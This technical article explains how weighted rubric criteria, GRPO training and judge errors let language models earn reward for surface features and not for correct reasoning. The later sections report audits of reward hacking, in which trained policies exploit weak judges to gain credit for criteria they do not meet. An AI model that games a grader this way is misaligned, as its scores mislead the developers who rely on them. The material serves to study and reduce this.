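# Reweighting grader criteria so that reward follows correct reasoning rather than surface features

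## How a graded answer becomes a reward

Reweighting grader criteria means changing how much each item on a scoring checklist counts towards the reward that trains a language model. Developers do this when a model earns points for surface features and loses few for getting the main inference wrong. Surface features, such as length, headings, generic coverage or stock caveats, can appear in an answer without sound reasoning. How this happens depends on how the grader turns an answer into a single number and how the training algorithm uses that number.

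The training method is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. A grader scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score is the algorithm's only measure of quality, so wherever the score differs from real quality, the algorithm trains the policy toward the score.

### Tasks without an answer key

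In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a short program that compares the final number with the known solution, or runs the code against test cases, and returns 1 or 0. Training on this score is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a neural network scorer. The method only works where a program can check the outcome.

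Many requests to a language model can't be checked this way. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties of these open-ended tasks: no automatic verifier of overall quality exists, an answer has to satisfy several requirements at once, and many different answers are valid. Because valid answers vary, simple comparison with a reference answer doesn't work. A good reply to a medical question, for example, may share few words with the reference.

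For a long time the usual substitute was a learned reward model. People, or another model, look at pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers fit a network to those choices so that it gives any answer a single number *r*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

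$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Fitting the model means choosing the network that makes the recorded preferences most probable. The model has no stated criteria and no weights for criteria. If the preferred answers in the data tended to be longer, length can affect the score even though nobody decided that it should. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, say these models tend to overfit to response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

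A developer can also skip the fitting and ask an existing language model, called a judge, to rate the answer, say from 1 to 10. This needs no preference data, but judges have their own biases. Wolfe lists biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position in the prompt and the judge's own writing. If the prompt asks only for a rating, the judge also has to decide what counts as quality.

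### Rubrics and the weighted sum

With a rubric, the judge no longer makes that decision. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria against which the grader scores an answer. The word comes from educational measurement, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces how rubrics spread from evaluating language models to training them. In most of the work relevant here, each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition specific to one prompt, such as "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours". The judge reads the answer and returns a verdict on each criterion. The grader consists of the criteria, the weights, the judge, and the aggregation, which is the rule that combines the verdicts into one reward.

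Gunjal and colleagues gave the approach its common form. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let the rubric have *k* criteria, let *w<sub>j</sub>* be the weight of criterion *j*, and let *c<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Then

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The reward is the number of points the answer earned divided by the total available, which makes rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with twenty. The verifiable case is the special case of a rubric with one criterion and one check.

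They call this explicit aggregation and compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the answer and the whole rubric, including importance labels, and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on medical and scientific questions, and implicit aggregation did best overall. On 1,000 held-out medical conversations, the model scored 23.9% after training on ratings made without a rubric and 35.9% after training with implicit aggregation and model-written rubrics. They found fixed weighted sums brittle but easier to control and interpret. This matters for reweighting because explicit aggregation lets a developer set how many minor criteria an important one is worth. Under implicit aggregation, the developer can change a criterion's importance label, but how much the label counts depends on the judge.

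Explicit aggregation is also the most common method. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes summing or averaging the scores as the default, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats the weighted sum as standard.

HealthBench is one of two rubric collections that recur throughout this literature. The benchmark has 5,000 medical dialogues, and Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them. Researchers use it mainly to test models, though some train on part of it and hold out the rest.

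*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training dataset of the same name, with about 110,000 questions and their rubrics in five domains: medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. Language models wrote the criteria, with an average of more than 30 per question in medicine and writing. Rule-based programs check the simple criteria, such as word counts, and a judge handles the rest.

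### Negative weights

Some criteria describe faults, and rubric writers often give these a negative weight. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of a HealthBench rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it fails to recommend professional help should headaches, tingling, weakness or numbness develop. (The deduction is for an omission, so the way to escape it is to add a sentence. A minus sign does not by itself make a rubric reward restraint.)

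Papers differ in how they handle criteria with negative weights. HealthBench scoring divides the signed total by the sum of the positive weights, so a bad answer can score below zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the same fraction but clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reward the answer for each fault it avoids and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues reword each fault as a desirable trait ("avoids misinformation") and give it a positive weight.

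Suppose the three neck-pain criteria were the whole rubric:

| Answer | Signed total ÷ positive weights | Same, clipped to 0–1 | Credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture advice, no warning signs | 4/15 = 0.27 | 0.27 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| Warning signs only | 0/15 = 0 | 0 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| None of the three | −5/15 = −0.33 | 0 | 0/20 = 0 |

The first and last columns differ only by a shift and a change of scale, so they rank the answers to any one prompt in the same order. Clipping, however, loses information, because the answer that warns about numbness and the answer that offers nothing both score zero. A policy that produces only these two answers gets no signal favoring the first.

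### Where weights come from

Experts set the weights in some cases. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria and assigned the points, though *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, objects that they did so without a transparent rationale for ranking one element above another. Experts are expensive, so a language model usually sets the weights in training data. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a model writes the checklist and rates each item's importance from 0 to 100. Gunjal and colleagues prompted a model for 7 to 20 criteria per question, with a weight of 1 to 5 for each desirable item and −1 or −2 for each pitfall.

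In response to the same prompt, the model also gives a label. In the explicit-aggregation runs, hand-set values for the labels replaced the model's numbers: Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3, Pitfall 0.9. This conversion raises a pitfall's weight from at most two fifths of an essential item's to nine tenths. Neither figure comes from evidence about answer quality. Fan and colleagues mention more systematic methods, in which developers learn weights from preference data, derive them from correlations among criteria or adapt them during training.

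The prompt defines an essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but in a weighted sum, missing an essential criterion only lowers the score. One of the paper's sample questions concerns a man with severe metabolic acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The textbook formula yields 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. Stating the safe dose is labeled "essential" and carries 5 of the rubric's 22 positive points. Applying the formula also carries 5 points. An answer that correctly computes 780 mEq and then recommends all of it fails on the one point that could hurt the patient, but missing that criterion forfeits only 23% of the available reward.

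### A worked example

A simpler medical question makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A disease has a prevalence of 1%. A test for it comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and 9% of people who don't (its false-positive rate). If somebody tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

The numbers are those of Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, where the disease is breast cancer and the test is mammography. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 test positive anyway. That makes 98 positive results, of which 9 are real, or 9.2%. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, work the same problem through Bayes' rule:

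$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.09} \approx 9\%$$

Using the prevalence is the key reasoning step here, meaning an inference without which the answer is wrong or unsupported. People easily skip it. When Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists the question, 60% of them answered 80% to 90%. That is close to the sensitivity, which is the chance of a positive test given the disease, but the correct answer is the chance of disease given a positive test.

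A rubric for this question might have a key step worth 5 points and four lesser items, and a grader might use it to score two answers. One is a single line with the calculation and "about 9%". The other is a well-organised page that explains what sensitivity is, recommends a follow-up test and a visit to the doctor, and puts the chance of disease at 90%.

| Criterion | Weight | Terse answer, "about 9%" | Polished answer, "90%" |
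|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the prevalence and reaches about 9% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Defines sensitivity | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests further tests | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses headings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **12** | **5/12 = 0.42** | **7/12 = 0.58** |

The wrong answer scores higher, even though all ten of the judge's verdicts are correct and the rubric gives the key step by far the largest weight. That step is worth 5 points, two and a half times as much as any other item, but the other four together are worth 7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, meaning that an answer makes up for a missed important criterion by meeting several easy ones. An answer that met every criterion would score 12/12 and beat both, so the rubric still ranks a complete answer first. The problem arises among the partial answers that a model actually produces while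 it is still learning.

### From reward to training: GRPO

Most of the studies of rubric rewards train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers: 64 in that paper, 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*, 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The grader scores all of them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

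$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An answer's advantage measures how much better or worse it scored than the other answers to the same prompt. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Many implementations also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting version.

Because only the relative score counts, shifting or rescaling all the rewards for a given prompt doesn't change the advantages, so the two unclipped ways of handling negative weights give the same result. The size of a lead can also have no effect. Suppose a group contains four answers to the test question, two terse and correct ones that score 5/12 and two polished and wrong ones that score 7/12. The average is 6/12 and the standard deviation is 1/12, so the correct answers get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1. If the wrong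 answers are stripped down until they score 6/12, their lead falls from two points to one, but the advantages are still −1 and +1.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that, in rubric training generally, the algorithm does not attribute credit to the tokens that satisfied a particular criterion. The update therefore reinforces equally the polished answer's headings, its definition of sensitivity and the sentence that puts the risk at 90%.

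Including a complete answer in the group helps, but less than one might hope. If the four rewards are 12/12, 7/12, 7/12 and 5/12, the complete answer gets an advantage of about +1.6 and the two polished wrong answers get about −0.3 each. The terse correct answer gets about −1.1, so training discourages it more strongly than it does the wrong ones.

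## Why a stated weight differs from its effect

In the test question, the key step had the largest weight, but the wrong answer still scored higher. A weight sets only how many points a criterion is worth. The criterion's effect on the ranking of answers, and through it on the policy, also depends on the other criteria in the rubric, how often the policy already meets the criterion, and how well the judge recognizes it.

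Composite indicators, such as university league tables, also add up weighted scores. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six of these indicators and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched each variable's influence on the result.

### How heavy the key step has to be

Take a correct answer A, which contains the key step, and a wrong answer B, which lacks it, and assume for now that the judge makes no errors. Criteria that both answers meet add the same points to each and cancel out. Let *W<sub>A</sub>* be the points that only A earns on the other criteria and *W<sub>B</sub>* the points that only B earns there. A ranks higher exactly when

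$$w_{\text{key}} > W_B - W_A$$

In the example, B leads by 7 points on the minor items. The correct answer loses if the key item has a weight of 5, ties at 7, and wins at 8, where it scores 8/15 to B's 7/15.

The key weight has to exceed the sum of all the other weights, and so make up more than half of the total, to guarantee this result for every possible pair of answers. (Weights of faults count towards that sum at their absolute value, because A might commit a fault that B avoids.) In a rubric of 30 otherwise equal criteria, the key criterion would have to be worth more than the other 29 combined. If a developer wants several key steps in strict order of priority, each weight has to exceed the sum of all the weights below it. The smallest whole-number weights that do this are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

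Ordinary reweighting stops well short of this. In one medical experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of the criteria tagged as critical, which were 13.5% of all criteria, and removed the points for formatting and duplicates. If all weights had started equal, the critical criteria would then have held about 38% of the available points. In a rubric of 30 items, each critical criterion would be worth three points, and the ordinary ones about twenty combined.

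Most comparisons need a smaller key weight than the guarantee requires. If the terse answer also advised seeing a doctor, the polished answer's lead would drop to 5, and a key weight of 6 would be enough. The required weight therefore depends on the answers the policy writes, and it rises as the policy learns to collect more minor points.

Paruolo and colleagues describe the ratio of two weights as a rate of substitution, meaning how much of one variable makes up for a loss in another. Raising a variable's weight means that more of the other is needed to offset a loss in it, whereas requiring several criteria to be met together can prevent one from making up for another.

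For robot training, *Prism-GRPO* (2026) adds a quality score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight λ, to the reward for completing a task. When λ is below 1, a failed attempt always scores below a successful one. With λ at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, training on two tasks needed 41% to 56% fewer attempts to match the success rate of training on success alone. At λ = 1, where a failure can tie with a success, the reduction fell to 25% on a pot-lifting task and 3% on a task with a can. At λ = 2, the robot never reached the target success rate on the can task, but the pot task needed 53% fewer attempts and showed the largest quality gain of all. A λ above 1 therefore allows a failed attempt to outscore a successful one but doesn't guarantee that it will. The effect presumably depends largely on how high a quality score a failed attempt can get.

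### Easy points and hard points

The dominance condition compares finished answers. Training also has to find a direction in which to improve, and here the difficulty of each criterion matters. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion *j*, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

An extra percentage point of *p<sub>j</sub>* adds the same amount to the reward however hard it was to gain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a correct triage decision (how urgently a patient needs care) and a reminder to stay hydrated. If both have the same weight, the reward doesn't favor the triage decision, which takes clinical reasoning the policy can't do reliably, over the reminder, which the policy can already produce easily.

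Unequal weights only partly fix this. Suppose a certain amount of training could either raise the share of answers earning each of the three 2-point items in the example from 50% to 90%, or raise the share earning the key step from 5% to 15%. The minor items would add 2.4 expected points per answer and the key step 0.5. With a weight of 8, the key step would still add only 0.8. It would need a weight of 24 to match the minor items, more than three times the weight that settles the ranking of the two finished answers.

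Once nearly every answer has headings and a caveat, the policy can gain only from the harder criteria, but whether it ever gets to them depends on the length of the run and the number of easy items. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence. The policy soon meets criteria such as fluency and format, while subtle trade-offs stay unmet for longer and fixed weights keep their emphasis on what the policy has already mastered. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of presence-based criteria met (those an answer meets by including something) rose by 14.9 points, while the share of absence-based criteria met (those that require avoiding something or being correct) fell by 2.0. This fits the argument that the policy favors criteria that are easier to meet, but presence-based criteria also carried most of the weight, so the result doesn't isolate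 the effect of ease. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents the argument as a claim about the objective, not as a proof of what the training algorithm will do.

### Overlapping criteria

Adding a criterion can change a rubric's balance even when the existing weights stay the same. Suppose someone adds "recommends discussing the result with a specialist" to the example, for 2 points. The polished answer, B, already earned 4 points for recommending further tests and seeing a doctor, and one more sentence raises that to 6. The rubric now has three criteria that reward essentially the same property. B's lead on the minor items grows from 7 to 9, so a key weight of 8 is no longer enough to offset it.

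Overlapping criteria are common in rubrics that language models write. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tagged 11.3% of the criteria in its medical training data as duplicates, and criteria can overlap without being duplicates.

Paruolo and colleagues show the size of the effect with the example of a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. They measure each indicator's influence as its squared correlation with the total score. If the three indicators are independent and have equal spread, each has an influence of one third. If teaching and administration instead have a correlation of 0.7, the influence of publications drops to 0.23 and that of the other two rises to 0.66 each, so teaching counts almost three times as much as publications at the same stated weight. This happens because staff who do well in one of the correlated indicators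 tend to do well in the other, so the two move the total in the same direction.

Overlap between criteria can also increase the influence of the key step. A rubric with separate criteria for mentioning the prevalence, using it in the calculation and reaching 9% would reward the same reasoning three times. In principle, a developer could measure the correlations between criteria and set the weights to compensate. But for the indicators Paruolo and colleagues studied, the correlations often meant that no set of non-negative weights could produce the influence the designers had stated.

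### Criteria that do not vary within a group

The indicators' effects on the dean's index also differ from their stated weights if the indicators differ in spread. If all three are independent and publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two, then by the same measure publications count seven times as much as either of the others. An indicator on which everyone scores the same can't affect the ranking.

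In GRPO, a criterion often has no effect on the update, whatever its weight. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so a criterion that all the sampled answers meet adds the same amount to each reward and to the average, leaving the differences unchanged. A criterion that none of them meets also leaves the differences unchanged. If the answers all score the same on every criterion, their rewards are equal and, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

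Key steps are especially exposed to this because a policy in training may rarely get them right. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of *N* answers contains both successes and failures, when each answer succeeds with probability *p*:

$$m = 1-(1-p)^N-p^N$$

If half of all answers meet a criterion, 99% of groups of eight will include both answers that meet it and answers that don't. If 2% of answers contain a key step, only 15% of groups will be mixed in this way. Success also has less effect when it is rare within a mixed group. According to *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), the training signal from a yes-or-no reward is largest when half of the answers succeed.

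In the other 85% of groups the minor criteria decide the whole update. The algebra appears in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025), which combines an accuracy reward and a diversity reward with weights δ and 1 − δ. The variance of the total within a group is

$$\delta^2\,\text{Var}(R_{\text{acc}})+(1-\delta)^2\,\text{Var}(R_{\text{div}})+2\delta(1-\delta)\,\text{Cov}(R_{\text{acc}},R_{\text{div}})$$

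If every answer in the group is wrong, accuracy is constant and only the middle term remains. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1 − δ, so the advantages are the same as if diversity had been the only reward. Suppose all eight answers to the test question give 90% and earn the three 2-point items, and four of them also have headings. Those four score 7 points and the others score 6, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Raising the key weight from 5 to 80 doesn't change these advantages.

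A worthless criterion can do harm even at a low weight. *Prism-GRPO* replaced the quality score with random numbers. On the pot task, training missed the target at every weight tested, including 0.2. On the can task, it reached the target at 0.2 and 0.5 but not at 0.9 or above. The random numbers broke ties in groups where every attempt had failed, so those groups produced updates. Training on success alone would have skipped them.

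Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, report that during rubric training many important criteria are either already saturated or still too hard for the policy, and that the criteria that separate the sampled answers are not necessarily those with the largest weights. To address this, they use policy-aware weights, which change as the policy changes.

A theorem by Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, suggests that any fixed weights will fall short. They treat criteria like exam questions. Each answer has a single quality *z*, and the probability *P<sub>j</sub>* of meeting criterion *j* rises with *z* along an S-shaped curve. The criterion's difficulty *b<sub>j</sub>* is the quality at which the curve crosses one half, and its discrimination *a<sub>j</sub>* sets how steeply the curve rises. The best weights for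 telling a slightly better answer from a slightly worse one are then

$$w_j \propto \frac{a_j\,\phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)}{P_j(1-P_j)}$$

where φ is the bell-shaped density of the normal distribution. These weights depend on *z*, so as soon as two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set is best at every level of quality.

The theorem depends on two strong assumptions, that the curve has a particular shape and that all the criteria measure one shared quality. With the similar logistic curve, the same model ranks answers by a fixed weighted sum, with each criterion's discrimination as its weight. The second assumption fails in the test question, where one answer is correct but terse and the other is wrong but thorough.

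### Reward gain

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no errors. Real judges make errors, and they make more on some criteria than on others. Fan and colleagues define the reward gain, Δ*<sub>k</sub>*, as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet criterion *k* minus its average score for answers that don't.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain Δ*<sub>k</sub>* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that credits every response. Truly meeting the criterion raises the total by *w<sub>k</sub>*Δ*<sub>k</sub>* on average, so the effective coefficient is the weight times the gain. Fan and colleagues offer this as a reason a benchmark's official importance weights did not reliably improve its rankings.

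Suppose the judge in the example makes no errors on the minor items but credits the key step in 90% of answers that contain it and 40% of answers that don't, perhaps because medical vocabulary makes an answer seem to address the prevalence. The gain on the key step is the difference between these rates, 0.5, so a weight of 8 has the effect of a weight of 4. The key step needs a weight above 14 for the correct answer to score higher on average.

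| Key weight | Effective weight | Perfect judge: correct vs wrong | Imperfect judge, on average: correct vs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.42 vs 0.58 | 0.38 vs 0.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.53 vs 0.47 | 0.48 vs 0.68 |
| 14 | 7 | 0.67 vs 0.33 | 0.60 vs 0.60 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.70 vs 0.30 | 0.63 vs 0.58 |

Even a weight of 16 only corrects the average. In a single grading, the correct answer wins only if the judge credits its key step and doesn't give the wrong answer the same credit. If the judge's errors are independent, that happens 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time at any weight above 7. Increasing the weight further makes the correct answer win by more, but not more often.

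Low gains occur in practice. Fan and colleagues measured them on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every criterion, using the small model Mistral-7B as the judge. With yes-or-no verdicts, the mean gain was 0.71 and the standard deviation was about 0.37. They estimated each gain from one small group of answers, so some of that spread is due to chance.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested for false credit. They took 1,000 answers that the judge had credited on some criterion and had another model delete everything the criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the model instead deleted only the generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Because all the answers had already received credit, the test can't measure the exact gain, but removing the required content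 made much less difference than it should have.

In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the judge gives it credit for only remarking that guidelines differ between regions. Fan and Yoon point out that if a criterion reads "considers the patient's location" instead of "asks for the patient's location", answers like this one earn the points at any weight. Reweighting can't fix the wording, and if the false credit is common, a higher weight increases the reward for it.

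### Splitting a difference in reward

Fan and colleagues use the reward gain to separate the reasons why a grader ranks two answers as it does. They first write the judge's score for answer *i* on criterion *k* as

$$D_{ik}=a_k+\Delta_k Y_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ik}$$

where *Y<sub>ik</sub>* is 1 if the answer truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, *a<sub>k</sub>* is the average score of answers that don't meet it, and ε*<sub>ik</sub>* is the residual, the part of this particular score that the averages don't explain. The reward is the mean over *K* equally weighted criteria. When one subtracts the reward of answer *j* from that of answer *i*, the *a<sub>k</sub>* cancel. Writing each gain as the average gain Δ̄ plus a deviation then gives three terms:

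$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

*S<sub>i</sub>* is the number of criteria that answer *i* truly meets. The base signal is the difference that would remain if the judge distinguished met from unmet equally well on every criterion. The imbalance term is positive if the criteria met only by answer *i* have higher gains than those met only by answer *j*. If the weights are unequal, each criterion's share of the total weight replaces 1/*K*.

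In the example with a key weight of 8, the average gain over the five criteria is 0.9. The base signal favors the correct answer by 0.06, because that answer leads 8 points to 7. The imbalance term is −0.26, because the only criterion the correct answer meets is the one the judge handles badly. These two terms add up to the average deficit of 0.20 in the table. If the judge credits both answers with the key step in a particular grading, the residual lowers the correct answer's margin by another 0.27.

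Subtracting *a<sub>k</sub>* from each score and dividing by Δ*<sub>k</sub>* equalizes the gains, but it can make the grader's rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, using the true labels, which a developer normally wouldn't have. The percentage of groups that the grader ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

Dividing by the gain removes the imbalance but enlarges the residual, especially for the criteria with the smallest gains, where the judge is least informative. In the example, a credited key step would count as (1 − 0.4)/0.5 = 1.2 and an uncredited one as −0.8. The averages would be correct, at 1 for answers with the key step and 0 for answers without it, but at a weight of 8, one mistaken verdict would move the total by 16 points instead of 8.

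The imbalance also sometimes helps, so equalizing the gains removes this benefit as well as the harm. With the original scores, Mistral-7B ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer and 86.44% when it favored the worse one.

### Dual-Center Clipping

Fan and colleagues use a judge that gives each criterion a continuous score, the log-probability of answering "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". Because a very confident verdict on one criterion can outweigh modest differences on several others, they limit each criterion's influence, without trying to make the criteria equally influential.

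Dual-Center Clipping pools all the scores in a group, across answers and criteria, and sorts them. It splits the list into a low and a high cluster at the point that minimizes the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median. The two medians become the lower and upper limits. The method replaces any score outside the limits with the nearest limit, then takes the weighted average for each answer. With equal weights, no criterion can change the difference between two answers by more than the distance between the limits divided by *K*. The method needs no labels and recalculates the limits for each group.

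The table gives the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly. RubricHub-6 is much harder because each group has six answers and 16 criteria. Its labels come from model-based review.

| Judge and dataset | Original scores | Gains equalized | Dual-Center Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
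| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Clipping beat the original scores in all four settings, though only the last gain is large. A better judge helped far more. On RubricHub-6, replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raised the original scores' result by 22 points. Among the pairs for which Fan and colleagues could compute the imbalance, clipping corrected 74 and made 35 wrong. In 58 of the corrected pairs, the imbalance had favored the worse answer. Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit. With that limit alone, the grader ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 with both limits.

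The advantage was clearer in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, using three random seeds per method. The model scored 43.32 on WritingBench before training, 45.83 after training on the original scores, 48.53 after training on the judge's probability of "yes", and 52.24 after training on clipped scores. They did not train on yes-or-no verdicts, the usual form in rubric training. Clipping would not change those verdicts, because the two medians would be 0 and 1.

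The ranking tests also define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria. By that standard, the polished answer to the test question, which meets four criteria, should beat the terse one, which meets one. Clipping makes the reward reflect the number of criteria met more accurately, but four minor criteria can still outweigh the key step.

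## Audits of rubrics and of the models trained on them

Audits examine the rubrics developers use and the models trained on them. The most detailed audit is by Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, who trained models on rubric rewards and then graded the same answers in several ways.

An answer can earn undeserved reward through judge error, where the judge credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or through a rubric fault, where the judge applies every criterion correctly but the criteria and weights reward the wrong things. The polished 90% answer to the test question won because of a rubric fault, since all ten verdicts were correct. A better judge reduces judge error but doesn't fix a rubric fault.

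### How the audit separates the two faults

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on RubricHub rubrics for 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, for 19,806 science prompts. They trained it twice in each domain, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept all other settings identical.

A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers only for evaluation, not for training the policy. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, and most of its errors gave undeserved credit. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both domains. The panel's members are also language models, but they agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

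The audit checks for judge error by comparing the training judge with the panel on the same answers and rubrics. It checks for rubric faults by having the panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it (rubric-free judging).

### Judge error and the exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. For prompt *i* and criterion *k*, let *N<sub>ik</sub>* be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Let *J<sub>ik</sub>* be 1 if all three panel judges reject it now. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that the whole panel rejects:

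$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

If the judge starts crediting criteria worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. Requiring unanimity makes this a cautious estimate, because a credit that only two of the three panel judges reject doesn't count toward the rate.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In repeats of the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

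The rate can rise because the judge makes more errors or because real improvements become rarer. The policy did improve at first. In the weak-judge medical run, its score from the panel rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450. HealthBench, with its own judge and criteria, gave a similar picture. The score went from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and fell back to 27.7% at step 450, while the strong-judge run finished at 31.6%. The weak judge's own score kept rising and gave no sign that training should stop. (A signal computed from the policy's own token probabilities did peak near the right point.)

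### Three ways a judge gives false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why each verdict was wrong, then grouped the explanations into three types of roughly equal size.

In a partial-compound failure (36.0% of cases), the criterion requires several things and the judge credits it when the answer meets only some of them. One judge accepted a few relevant examples when the criterion asked for at least three, each explained. In the test question, a judge making this error would credit an answer with "uses the prevalence and reaches about 9%" when it mentions the prevalence but concludes 90%. The grading prompt instructed judges to credit a criterion only if every part was met.

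In an implicit-as-explicit failure (34.6%), the judge treats an unstated point as if the answer had stated it. One judge gave credit for a recommendation alone, although the criterion also required an explanation of why it was necessary. Similarly, a judge might credit an answer with stating that most positive results are false alarms when it only suggests a second test, because the suggestion seems to imply it.

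The remaining 29.4% are imprecise verification, in which the judge accepts a related concept or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. For example, a judge might accept an explanation of sensitivity when the criterion requires the chance of disease after a positive test. Fan and Yoon's stent example, in which a remark about regional differences earned credit for asking where the patient lives, seems to be another case.

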